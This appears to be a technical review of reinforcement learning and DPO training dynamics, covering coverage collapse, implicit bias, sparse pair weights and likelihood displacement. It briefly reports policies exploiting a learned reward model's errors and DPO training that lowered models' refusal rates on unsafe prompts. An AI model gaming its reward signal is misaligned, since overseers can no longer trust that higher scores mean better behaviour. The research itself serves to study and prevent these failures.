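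These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. That design partly explains why the correlations are negative, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of models. The direct comparison between runs is better evidence. It also shows that the advantage ends in longer runs with a learned reward model, where the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the model's errors. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL from the starting policy.

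A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second set of experiments, with public reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models, one reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. Ranking reward models by accuracy alone can't capture this, because variance depends on what the policy already produces.

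Multiplying every reward by 10 would multiply the reward variance by 100, but it is not an easy fix. If the KL weight β stays fixed, this changes the optimum in the same way as dividing β by 10. It also amplifies the noise in gradient estimates from samples. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends.

### When the best response becomes rarer

Huang and colleagues, whose work on response coverage supplied the exact mirror-descent path, prove that policy gradient can fail to keep the best response within reach, which makes slow progress matter more. Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build, with exact gradients and one logit per response.

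They choose a tolerance ε of at most 1/64 and consider a single prompt with the following responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε others | 0 | 1/2 in total, shared equally |

The reference policy has good coverage, since on average one in six of its samples is a best response. To get within ε of the maximum reward, a policy has to produce a best response at least two-thirds of the time.

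Theorem 2.1 covers every KL weight, including zero, and every learning rate α up to 1/5. If the policy is within ε of the maximum from step T onwards, then at some earlier step the probability of the best response was less than 7 · e^(−1/(4√ε)). The expected reward increases throughout this decline. The number of steps T is at least

e^(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · α · √ε)

For ε = 0.001, the probability of the best response falls from 16.7% to less than 0.3%, and with α = 1/5 training takes at least 680 steps. For ε = 0.0001, that probability falls below one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

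The same mechanism held back c in the three-response example. The second-best response is twice as common as the best one and has almost the same reward, so policy gradient pushes its logit up about twice as hard. The zero-reward responses are individually so rare that their logits hardly move. If we ignore the small reward gap, the best response loses probability when π₂² > π₁(1 − π₁), where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the best and second-best responses. At the start, the two sides of this inequality are 0.111 and 0.139, so the best response gains a little at first. It starts to lose probability when the second-best response reaches about 38%. As the best response becomes rarer, the push on its logit weakens further.

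A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The policy can get within ε of the maximum only if β is at most about 2.2ε, which is a very weak penalty. Reverse KL also penalizes a policy only slightly for dropping one of the reference's responses. The penalty acts through the same gradient, so its effect on the best response shrinks with that response's probability. When β is within that limit, the KL-regularized optimum produces the best response at least two-thirds of the time, but at ε = 0.001, a run heading for that optimum still passes through a policy that produces it less than 0.3% of the time.

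Earlier work had pointed to the same weakness. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) bounds the speed of convergence in terms of the lowest probability the policy has given the best action so far. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a problem with many successive decisions in which the logit of the best action keeps falling early in training. The newer theorem shows that this weakness can appear even with a single decision and a good starting policy.

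The theorem describes a worst case in which little reward is at stake. It guarantees that the best response falls below its starting probability only when ε is less than about 0.0045. The second-best response is then within 1.4% of the maximum reward, so a run that gets stuck on it loses very little. At ε = 0.0001, the policy that needs 57 billion steps to improve already earns a reward of about 0.9997. This kind of collapse can't happen on a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, because the expected reward is then the probability of a best response, and one can't fall while the other rises.

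A simulation with a larger reward gap better shows how much stopping early can matter in practice. Huang and colleagues gave the second-best response a reward of 0.8 and lowered the reference probability of the best response to 1/16. With 100 zero-reward responses, REINFORCE again lost coverage and stayed on a long reward plateau. It first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. A run stopped on the plateau would have missed about a fifth of the available reward.

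Online DPO can fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues consider a version with a squared loss that draws pairs from the current policy and keeps the original reference. They argue that it is prone to coverage collapse because it has the same solution as the KL-regularized objective. Uniform DPO shows that a shared solution doesn't establish this, but the gradients provide a stronger reason. If we treat the sampled pairs as fixed when differentiating, the gradient of this loss is exactly 4β times the policy gradient, with the sign reversed because one method minimizes and the other maximizes. The two methods therefore follow the same path when the learning rate is adjusted to match.

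### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference at regular intervals. Each round can then use a strong penalty, because it needs to make only a small improvement. This penalty keeps the policy close to the round's target and the gradient informative. The target is a mirror-descent step from the current policy, and such a step never makes a best response less likely. Over many rounds, the small improvements can add up to the maximum reward.

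In the simulation, resetting the reference every 100 steps brought the expected reward to 0.99 after 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps did so after 520. The penalty in these runs was about 30 times as strong as in the run with a fixed reference, where β was 0.042. A stronger penalty therefore made training faster, although with a fixed reference it would have kept the expected reward from reaching 0.99.

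For log-linear policies, Huang and colleagues prove that a version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps roughly proportional to C/ε³, where C measures the reference's response coverage, so the number grows polynomially in 1/ε rather than exponentially in 1/√ε. If each round is accurate enough, every intermediate policy also produces a best response at least half as often as the reference does on most prompts. Their analysis supports solving each round fairly well before the next reset. Common recipes instead take one to four gradient steps per round and either omit the penalty or treat it as they would with a fixed reference.

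The evidence for this account consists of proofs and a simulation with about 100 responses. Both treat each response as a single unit. Ackermann and colleagues did find that resets helped language models in summarization experiments, but they explained the benefit differently. It is unclear how often coverage collapse slows language model training.

Mirror descent's advantage also depends on exact updates. With one logit per response, the natural policy gradient gives the same step as mirror descent, because it cancels the weighting by probability. When developers estimate this step from samples, a rare response gets a large update whenever it is sampled. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that such methods can settle on a worse action after an unlucky run of samples and never try the best one again. Ordinary policy gradient concentrates probability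 on any one action slowly enough to keep sampling the best one.

The choice of baseline, a number subtracted from every reward before the update, can change which policy training reaches. In experiments with three actions, *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that natural policy gradient with a low baseline quickly became deterministic, sometimes on the wrong action. With a high baseline, every run ended at the best action, because sampling an action whose reward was below the baseline made the policy less likely to choose it again.

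## Which solution gradient descent prefers, and when the preference shows

When a loss has many equally good solutions, the optimizer determines which one training approaches. *Implicit bias* is an optimizer's tendency to reach a particular one, even though nothing in the objective favors it. This bias matters for DPO because, with one label per pair, very different policies can bring the loss close to zero.

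Suppose two parameters have to add up to 2, and training minimizes the squared error. Gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount at every step, so it reaches (1, 1) from (0, 0) and (2.5, −0.5) from (3, 0). In both cases it ends at the solution closest to where it started.

Explicit regularization, such as a KL penalty, adds a term to the objective, which changes which solutions are best. Early stopping does not change the objective, but uses a policy from partway through training. The implicit bias of gradient descent would remain even if training ran forever without a penalty.

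The example also applies to IPO, which uses a squared loss too. If the margins are linear in the parameters and some parameter setting gives every pair its target margin, gradient descent finds the smallest change to the starting parameters that achieves those margins. When labels never conflict, DPO's logistic loss has no minimum at any finite parameter setting, so there is no closest solution for gradient descent to reach.

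### The maximum-margin direction

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens instead. They studied logistic regression, which classifies each example by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. The data are *separable* if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Larger weights then always lower the loss, so the weights grow without bound. After t steps they are

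w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ. This is the *maximum-margin* direction, which makes the lowest score as high as possible for a given length of the weight vector.

An example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as its score rises, so after long training almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the lowest scores, called the *support vectors*.

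An example with ten preference pairs and two parameters that start at zero shows how slow this is. Nine pairs differ in politeness, and each unit of the first parameter adds 1 to β · m on all nine. The tenth pair differs in something else, and only the second parameter affects it, at the same rate. The two parameters are equal in the maximum-margin direction, so it lies at 45° to the first parameter's axis. The table follows gradient descent with very small steps, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Its last column gives the tenth pair's share of the total push from all ten pairs so far.

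| Time | Average loss | Direction | Tenth pair's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.69 | 6° | 10% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 7° | 11% |
| 100 | 0.021 | 26° | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 37° | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 40° | 46% |
| Limit | 0 | 45° | 50% |

All ten margins have the right sign from the first step. By time 100 the loss has fallen by 97%, but the direction has covered only about half of the distance to its limit. Soudry and colleagues prove that this is typical. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 2,000 to about 4 million.

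The DPO loss can approach zero in many ways, and the theorem also helps identify which one gradient descent takes. Suppose the reference produces responses a, b and c 1%, 9% and 90% of the time, and the only pair in the data prefers a to b. The loss approaches zero as b becomes rare relative to a, whatever happens to c. If each response has its own logit, gradient descent raises a's logit, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged, so in the limit the policy always produces a. But this limit can describe the policy badly even when the loss is close to zero. At β = 1, when the loss has fallen to 0.01, the policy produces a 10% of the time and c 89%. Getting a to 50% takes about 78 times as long as reaching that loss.

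### How Adam changes the limit

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's recent average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so parameters with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Early in training, Adam resembles *sign descent*, which moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down. If a pair's gradient is (3, 1), gradient descent changes the first parameter three times as much as the second, while sign descent changes both equally. In the ten-pair example, Adam's first step already points at 45°.

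*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that in linear logistic regression, Adam approaches a different maximum-margin direction from gradient descent. Adam's direction maximizes the margin when the length of the weight vector is measured by its largest entry rather than by Euclidean length. If the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/t, Adam converges in polynomial time, so it can reach its limit much sooner than gradient descent reaches its own.

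This result applies when every training step uses the full dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction instead. The learning-rate schedule also matters. Gronich and Vardi's *Watch Your Step* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which multiply several layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them. With more than two layers and a constant learning rate, Adam doesn't maximize any single kind of margin across all datasets and starting points, and its limit depends on where training began.

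Adam also adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam divides all of them by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent, so its final direction is the Euclidean one. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) calculates that, if the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates begin to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log(1/ε))². This expression is about 340 at the common setting of ε = 10⁻⁸. The weights still point almost exactly in the largest-entry direction at that time. Moving them a fixed distance towards the Euclidean direction takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, and 1/ε is 100 million at this setting.

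The theorem about Adam's true limit can be correct and still not describe any checkpoint that anyone will save. For a very long stretch of training, the theorem for ε = 0 describes Adam better, although it is strictly about a different algorithm.

### How DPO's pair weights change during training

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the maximum-margin theorem to DPO. They begin by *linearizing* the margin, which means approximating it by a straight line around the starting parameters. If Δθ is the change in the parameters, the margin of pair i is

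m_i ≈ φ_i · Δθ

where φ_i is the gradient of log π(y_w|x) minus the gradient of log π(y_l|x), both taken at the start of training. With this approximation, DPO is logistic regression with φ_i as the features of pair i. For log-linear policies the approximation is exact, because the normalizing sum cancels between the two responses.

Under gradient flow, the change in the parameters after time T is a weighted sum of these pair gradients:

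Δθ(T) = β · Σ_i A_i(T) · φ_i, where A_i(T) = ∫₀ᵀ σ(−β · m_i(t)) dt

The integrand is the coefficient of pair i's gradient in the update at time t. Every margin starts at zero, so every coefficient starts at ½, and the first update points along the average pair gradient. As training continues, pairs with large margins stop contributing and the weights A_i of the hard pairs keep growing. If some change in the parameters gives every pair a positive margin, the theorem applies, and the direction of Δθ approaches a combination of the gradients of a limited set of *support pairs*.

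To follow this in real models, Sasaki and Sato measured what share of the total weight belongs to the top 10% of pairs. Equal weights would give 10%. They used 1,000 pairs, from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data for GPT-2 and from UltraFeedback for the larger models:

| Model | After epoch 1 | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
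| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

After one epoch, the preference pairs had nearly equal weights in all four models, so the update resembles the average pair gradient or, with Adam, something closer to its sign. The average reflects what many pairs have in common, while the maximum-margin direction depends on the hardest few. A theorem about the limit therefore describes these early checkpoints no better than the optimum that DPO shares with RLHF does.

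The larger models concentrated their weights within three epochs, so a three-epoch recipe like Zephyr's may go well beyond the early phase. A single-epoch run like Olmo 3's probably does not, because it uses each pair once, with a strength of at most 1, so no pair can build up weight by staying difficult. If the average strength is 0.4 and the learning rate is constant, the top tenth of pairs can supply at most a quarter of the total weight.

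Training logs give a rough check, because a pair's current strength equals 1 − e^(−loss). A pair with a loss of 0.69 has a strength of 0.5, one with a loss of 0.4 has 0.33, and one with a loss of 0.1 has less than 0.1. If every pair's loss stays between 0.4 and 0.8 throughout a run, the top tenth of pairs can't account for more than 16% of the weight.

Concentration alone doesn't prove that a model is approaching the maximum-margin direction. Contradictory or mislabelled pairs that never reach a positive margin keep a strength of at least ½, so they would also come to dominate the sum, even on data that no policy can separate. Sasaki and Sato offer some further evidence from a smaller test with 100 pairs. They calculated that the linearized model has at most 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

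They wanted to explain why DPO changes relatively few parameters. They found that more than 90% of the entries in a typical φ_i are near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning, and they attribute this to tokens that the two responses share, whose gradients cancel. Each φ_i is sparse from the first step, but an average of thousands of sparse vectors can still be dense if their nonzero entries fall in different places. Even 11 pairs that each involve 5% of the parameters could together involve more than half. The part of the explanation that relies on a small number of support pairs therefore applies to long runs. A sparse update at an early checkpoint would need a different explanation, such as heavy overlap between the pairs' nonzero entries.

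### Guarantees for runs that stop

Im and Li (2024) prove in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* a result that holds after finitely many steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They consider prompts that fall into K pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept. If the concept is risk aversion, for example, the model has to answer "Yes" to statements a risk-averse person would make and "No" to the opposite ones. Each response is a single token, and only the model's last layer is trained.

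If the clusters are tight and large enough and don't share too many response tokens, then with high probability β · m lies between 0.027 and 1.10 for every training pair at some single time in training. All the margins then have the right sign, although the loss on some pairs may have fallen only from 0.69 to 0.68. The time required is proportional to K/β², so doubling the number of concepts doubles it, and halving β quadruples it.

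Each pair's strength stays between 0.25 and 0.5 during this period, so the weights A_i differ by at most a factor of two. The guarantee therefore applies while the weights are nearly equal. DPO can learn to separate the pairs correctly long before it has any of the properties of its limit.

The same holds for new prompts from the same clusters. With Q examples per cluster, the error rate is at most

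2KQ² · e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

This bound is below 1 only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. Im and Li also give a tighter bound, but the simple one is useful only for describing how error eventually shrinks with more data. An error here means a margin with the wrong sign, so the bound applies to reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy.

Their experiments are more informative about real models. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-7B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas from an Anthropic dataset. As the theory predicts, margins on both the training statements and new ones grew more slowly with more personas. They have no comparable guarantee for longer responses, where the tokens of different responses interact.

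Early stopping can also be better than convergence. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies noisy labels and a model with at least as many parameters as training examples. Such a model can fit every label, including those wrong by chance, so the training data are separable even though the population isn't, and gradient descent keeps increasing the weights. In the limit, the model is completely confident in its predictions, its average logistic loss on new data is infinite, and its predicted probabilities remain wrong however much training data it has. Stopping the same run at the right time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the dataset grows.

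Preference data with one label per pair have the same structure, so a model stopped early can estimate what raters prefer better than the converged one can, even though its training loss is higher.

Early stopping also helps when the task is only to predict which label is more likely. Wu and colleagues identify a class of problems in which any model that fits all n training labels has an excess error rate of at least about 1/√(log n). Squaring the number of examples reduces this bound by a factor of only 1.4. For these problems, the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy grows polynomially with that accuracy for early-stopped gradient descent, but exponentially for a model that fits every label.

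The proofs assume that training stops when the training loss falls to that of the true weights, or of a simplified version of them. In practice, nobody knows either set of weights. The obvious substitute is to choose the stopping time with a validation set, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

Wu and colleagues also extend the comparison between early stopping and ridge regression to the logistic loss. At every stopping time, gradient descent is within 45° of the solution with a matching squared penalty, and their lengths differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. This guarantee is too loose to distinguish the first step of gradient descent from its limit in the ten-pair example, where the direction turns by only 39° between the two.

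### Whether fine-tuning is close to linear

The weighted sum of pair gradients describes a language model only if the linear approximation holds. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. They used 16 or 64 examples per class and asked three things of each task:

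- Can a model with fixed gradient features reach at least 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning?
- Does the linearized version of the fine-tuned model recover at least half of the improvement?
- Do the gradient features stay roughly the same during training?

Eight tasks consistently passed. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the fixed-feature model scored 88.3% with 16 examples per class and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type and the prompt was just a colon, the scores were 56.0% and 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the approximation works when the prompt turns the task into one the model already does well, so the model needs to change only a little.

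DPO plausibly meets this condition, because it starts from a model that can already write reasonable responses. But the test was lenient, since a linearized model could pass while missing almost half of the improvement. The learning rate also matters. The fixed-feature model solved AG News, a news classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't behave linearly there. The researchers attribute this to their learning-rate search, which selected a larger rate because it performed best. Developers who tune DPO's learning rate this way may also leave the linear regime.

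*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) bounds the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearized version when training includes a penalty on the squared distance from the starting parameters. The bound increases with training time, and grows with the square of that time as the penalty approaches zero, so linearization is safest for short runs.

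Their results are weaker than the title suggests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty reduced the distance the parameters moved from 2.52 to 0.29, but it reduced the gap between the two models' outputs only from 2.79 to 1.71. A weak penalty produced the largest gap, 3.40. Staying close to the starting parameters helped, but it did not make the model nearly linear.

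*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites Malladi and colleagues' work among recent evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly linear. It also cites proofs that fully nonlinear networks can learn some targets from fewer examples than fixed-feature methods, because they learn new features from the data. The weighted sum couldn't fully describe a DPO run that learned new features.

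None of these experiments involves DPO on long responses, and Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout the training of large models. The conclusion that the parameters follow the weighted sum depends on the approximation, but their measurements of A_i don't, because they come from the network's actual margins. A developer could check the conclusion at any checkpoint by comparing each pair's actual margin with φ_i · Δθ.

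### A bias along the whole path

An implicit bias can take effect before training converges. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, distinguish a *strong* bias, convergence to one particular solution, from a *weak* bias, which only favours a region of good solutions. They prove a weak bias that holds at every iteration, so it also applies to a run that stops early.

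Actor-critic is a form of reinforcement learning in which one component, the critic, estimates how valuable each action is, and another, the actor, makes the valuable actions more likely. The version they study has no KL penalty, no bonus for randomness and no forced exploration. Many policies may be optimal if several actions are equally good. Let π̄ be the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which chooses equally among all the best actions in each situation. With high probability, every policy π_i along the path satisfies

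KL(π̄‖π_i) ≤ log k + 1/(1 − γ)²

where k is the number of actions and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. Because this divergence averages over the actions of π̄, the bound limits how rare any of the best actions can become.

The limit is weak when future rewards count heavily. At γ = 0.99, the second term is 10,000 nats, which would allow the probability of a best action to fall almost to zero. The proof also requires rewards and transitions to be linear in known features, and the sample size it guarantees to be sufficient for an error of ε grows as 1/ε¹⁶.

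In the simpler case of a single decision with exact rewards, the actor's update is a mirror-descent step, which preserves the ratios between equally good actions. Because the actor starts by choosing uniformly, the best actions remain equally likely. A language model starts from a reference policy that is far from uniform, so the same update would keep its best responses in unequal proportions. The apparent bias towards high entropy is, in this simpler case, a bias towards the starting policy. Reinforcement learning on language models shows a related tendency to stay at a small KL from the reference. Ordinary policy gradient doesn't preserve the ratios between equally good actions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

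## Where probability moves during DPO training

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin, which can grow whether the preferred response rises or falls. Suppose the reference produces the preferred response 20% of the time, the rejected one 20% and everything else 60%. The margin could grow by 2 nats in either of these ways:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
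| Reference | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Preferred +1 nat, rejected −1 | 54% | 7% | 38% |
| Preferred −3 nats, rejected −5 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |

At β = 1, the loss on the pair is 0.13 in both cases, but in the last row nearly all the probability has moved to responses that nobody labelled. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore warns that predicting preferences accurately doesn't show that a model generates better responses.

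The RLHF optimum, by contrast, fixes the probability of every response. It raises the probability of responses whose reward is above β · log Z(x) and lowers the rest. In the earlier example with three responses, this threshold is 0.56, so response a, with a reward of 0, falls from 70% to 40%. It would fall even if raters preferred it to a worse response, so a drop in a preferred response's probability is not always a fault. At the optimum, though, the lost probability goes to responses with higher rewards, and the DPO loss on a single pair doesn't ensure that.

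Lowering the probability of a long response directly transfers a negligible amount of probability to other responses, because a response with a log-probability of, for example, −247 has almost none. The decrease matters because it reflects changes in how the model chooses each token, which also affect similar responses.

### One gradient step

Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out how a small DPO step on one pair changes the two probabilities. In log-probabilities, the changes are proportional to:

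- preferred: ‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l
- rejected: s_w · s_l − ‖s_l‖²

The term s_w · s_l measures how far the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way. When it exceeds ‖s_w‖², pushing the rejected response down lowers the preferred one by more than the direct upward push raises it, and both responses become less likely. Suppose s_w has length 1, s_l has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so s_w · s_l is 1.2. The preferred response then changes by −0.2 units and the rejected one by −2.8, so the margin still grows by 2.6.

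The change in the margin is ‖s_w − s_l‖², which is never negative, so the preferred response's log-probability can't fall by more than the rejected one's. Jian and colleagues conclude the same about probabilities, but this isn't true of probabilities. In the example, if the preferred response starts at 50% and the rejected one at 1%, the preferred response loses more than three times as much probability as the rejected one.

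A DPO step on a single pair can lower the preferred response's log-probability only because responses share parameters. If each response had its own logit, the step would raise that log-probability in proportion to 1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x), which is always positive.

Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, affects where the freed probability goes. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A gradient step that pushes down the 5% token raises each of the other logits in proportion to that token's current probability. The 60% token gains so much that the 25% and 10% tokens lose probability too, although nothing in the data disfavors them. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*. If the step pushes down the 60% token instead, all three of the others gain. Squeezing is therefore worst when the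 rejected response is already unlikely.

In DPO, the downward push on the rejected response has squeezing as a side effect, and the upward push on the preferred response has the opposite side effect. The two side effects cancel at positions where the preceding words are the same in both responses. After the responses diverge, only the downward push acts directly on the rejected response's later tokens, so the upward push can counter squeezing there only through shared parameters.

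Measurements on language models fit this account. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia 410M on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.9 nats and that of the rejected responses by 26.4, while that of the model's most likely responses rose by 5.9. Unrelated responses fell by 27.6 nats, more than the rejected ones did.

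The model's most likely response can gain probability even when the preferred responses do. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. They left the model's most likely answer out of both sets. Training made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer.

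### Likelihood displacement and refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the log-probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-token answers. After an epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The preferred token's probability dropped by between 21 and 96 percentage points at its lowest. These are some of the averages over ten prompts:

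| Model | Preference | Preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, and variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

The largest drop in probability was benign, because the model still answered yes in a different spelling. The size of a drop alone therefore doesn't show how harmful it is.

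A simplified model shows how training on "No over Never" can produce "Yes". It represents Yes by the number +1, No by −1 and Never by −2. A token's logit is its number times the model's hidden state, also a single number, plus a constant for that token that training doesn't change. Training the model to favour No over Never moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is also the direction of Yes. If the probabilities of No, Never and Yes start at 85%, 5% and 10%, a move that adds 2 nats to the margin of No over Never changes them to 13%, 0.1% and 86%. Real models have thousands of dimensions and training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same kind of geometry governs the fall in the preferred token's probability.

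For longer responses, the researchers derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the model's hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses. The score is H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖², which has the same form as the condition for a falling preferred response, with hidden states in place of gradients. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The probability of the preferred responses rose in sets with low scores and fell further as scores increased. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict the falls.

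Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt and trained the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over a similar one. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on test prompts fell similarly. The models had generated the answers themselves, so on-policy data did not prevent displacement here.

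Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but beyond that the rates fell again. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction-following, where displacement may be mostly benign.

### Preferred responses can rise before they fall

In some runs, displacement appears only after an initial improvement. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small network with four prompts and ten responses: four preferred, four rejected and two absent from the data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it while the unseen responses gained. The effect was milder when the preferred and rejected responses each started at 12%, as if sampled from the model, than when they each started at 2%. With the 12% start, the best response reached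 about 60%.

Jian and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The probability of the preferred responses rose slowly and then declined, while that of the rejected ones fell throughout. They also tracked the term ‖s_w‖² − s_w · s_l, which went from positive to negative during training.

A likely reason the sign changes is that the two gradients change in length. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.99 for a token at 1%. As preferred tokens become more likely and rejected ones less likely, s_l tends to grow relative to s_w, until the downward push can outweigh the upward one.

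Yan and colleagues instead point to the slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability, which is π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) times as steep for the rejected response. This ratio partly reflects the choice of units, since the slopes with respect to log-probability are equal in magnitude for the two responses.

Longer runs show how far the decline can go. Sasaki and Sato recorded average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium on 100 training pairs:

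| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Someone watching only the gap would see steady progress. These measurements start after the first epoch, so they can't show whether the probability of the preferred responses rose earlier.

Preferred responses can become less likely within the first epoch of DPO training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, found this in models that take both images and text, which they trained for one epoch (10,000 steps) on about 320,000 pairs. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts for four epochs. Of the preferred responses that were less likely after the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in every later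 epoch.

The stopping point can therefore determine whether a checkpoint produces preferred responses more or less often than the reference. The point at which their probability changes direction depends on the data, the learning rate and the starting model, so a developer can't identify it from the number of epochs. The loss doesn't identify it either, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the best win rate. To detect the change, a developer has to log the preferred responses' log-probabilities separately from the margin.

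### Raising one response while suppressing the other

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition for avoiding displacement at a given step. They let a loss push the preferred response up with strength d_w and the rejected one down with strength d_l. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is usually positive in fine-tuning. The preferred response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

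ρ · ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) · ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖

Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Both responses become less probable below it and more probable above it. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike, and vanishes when ρ reaches 1.

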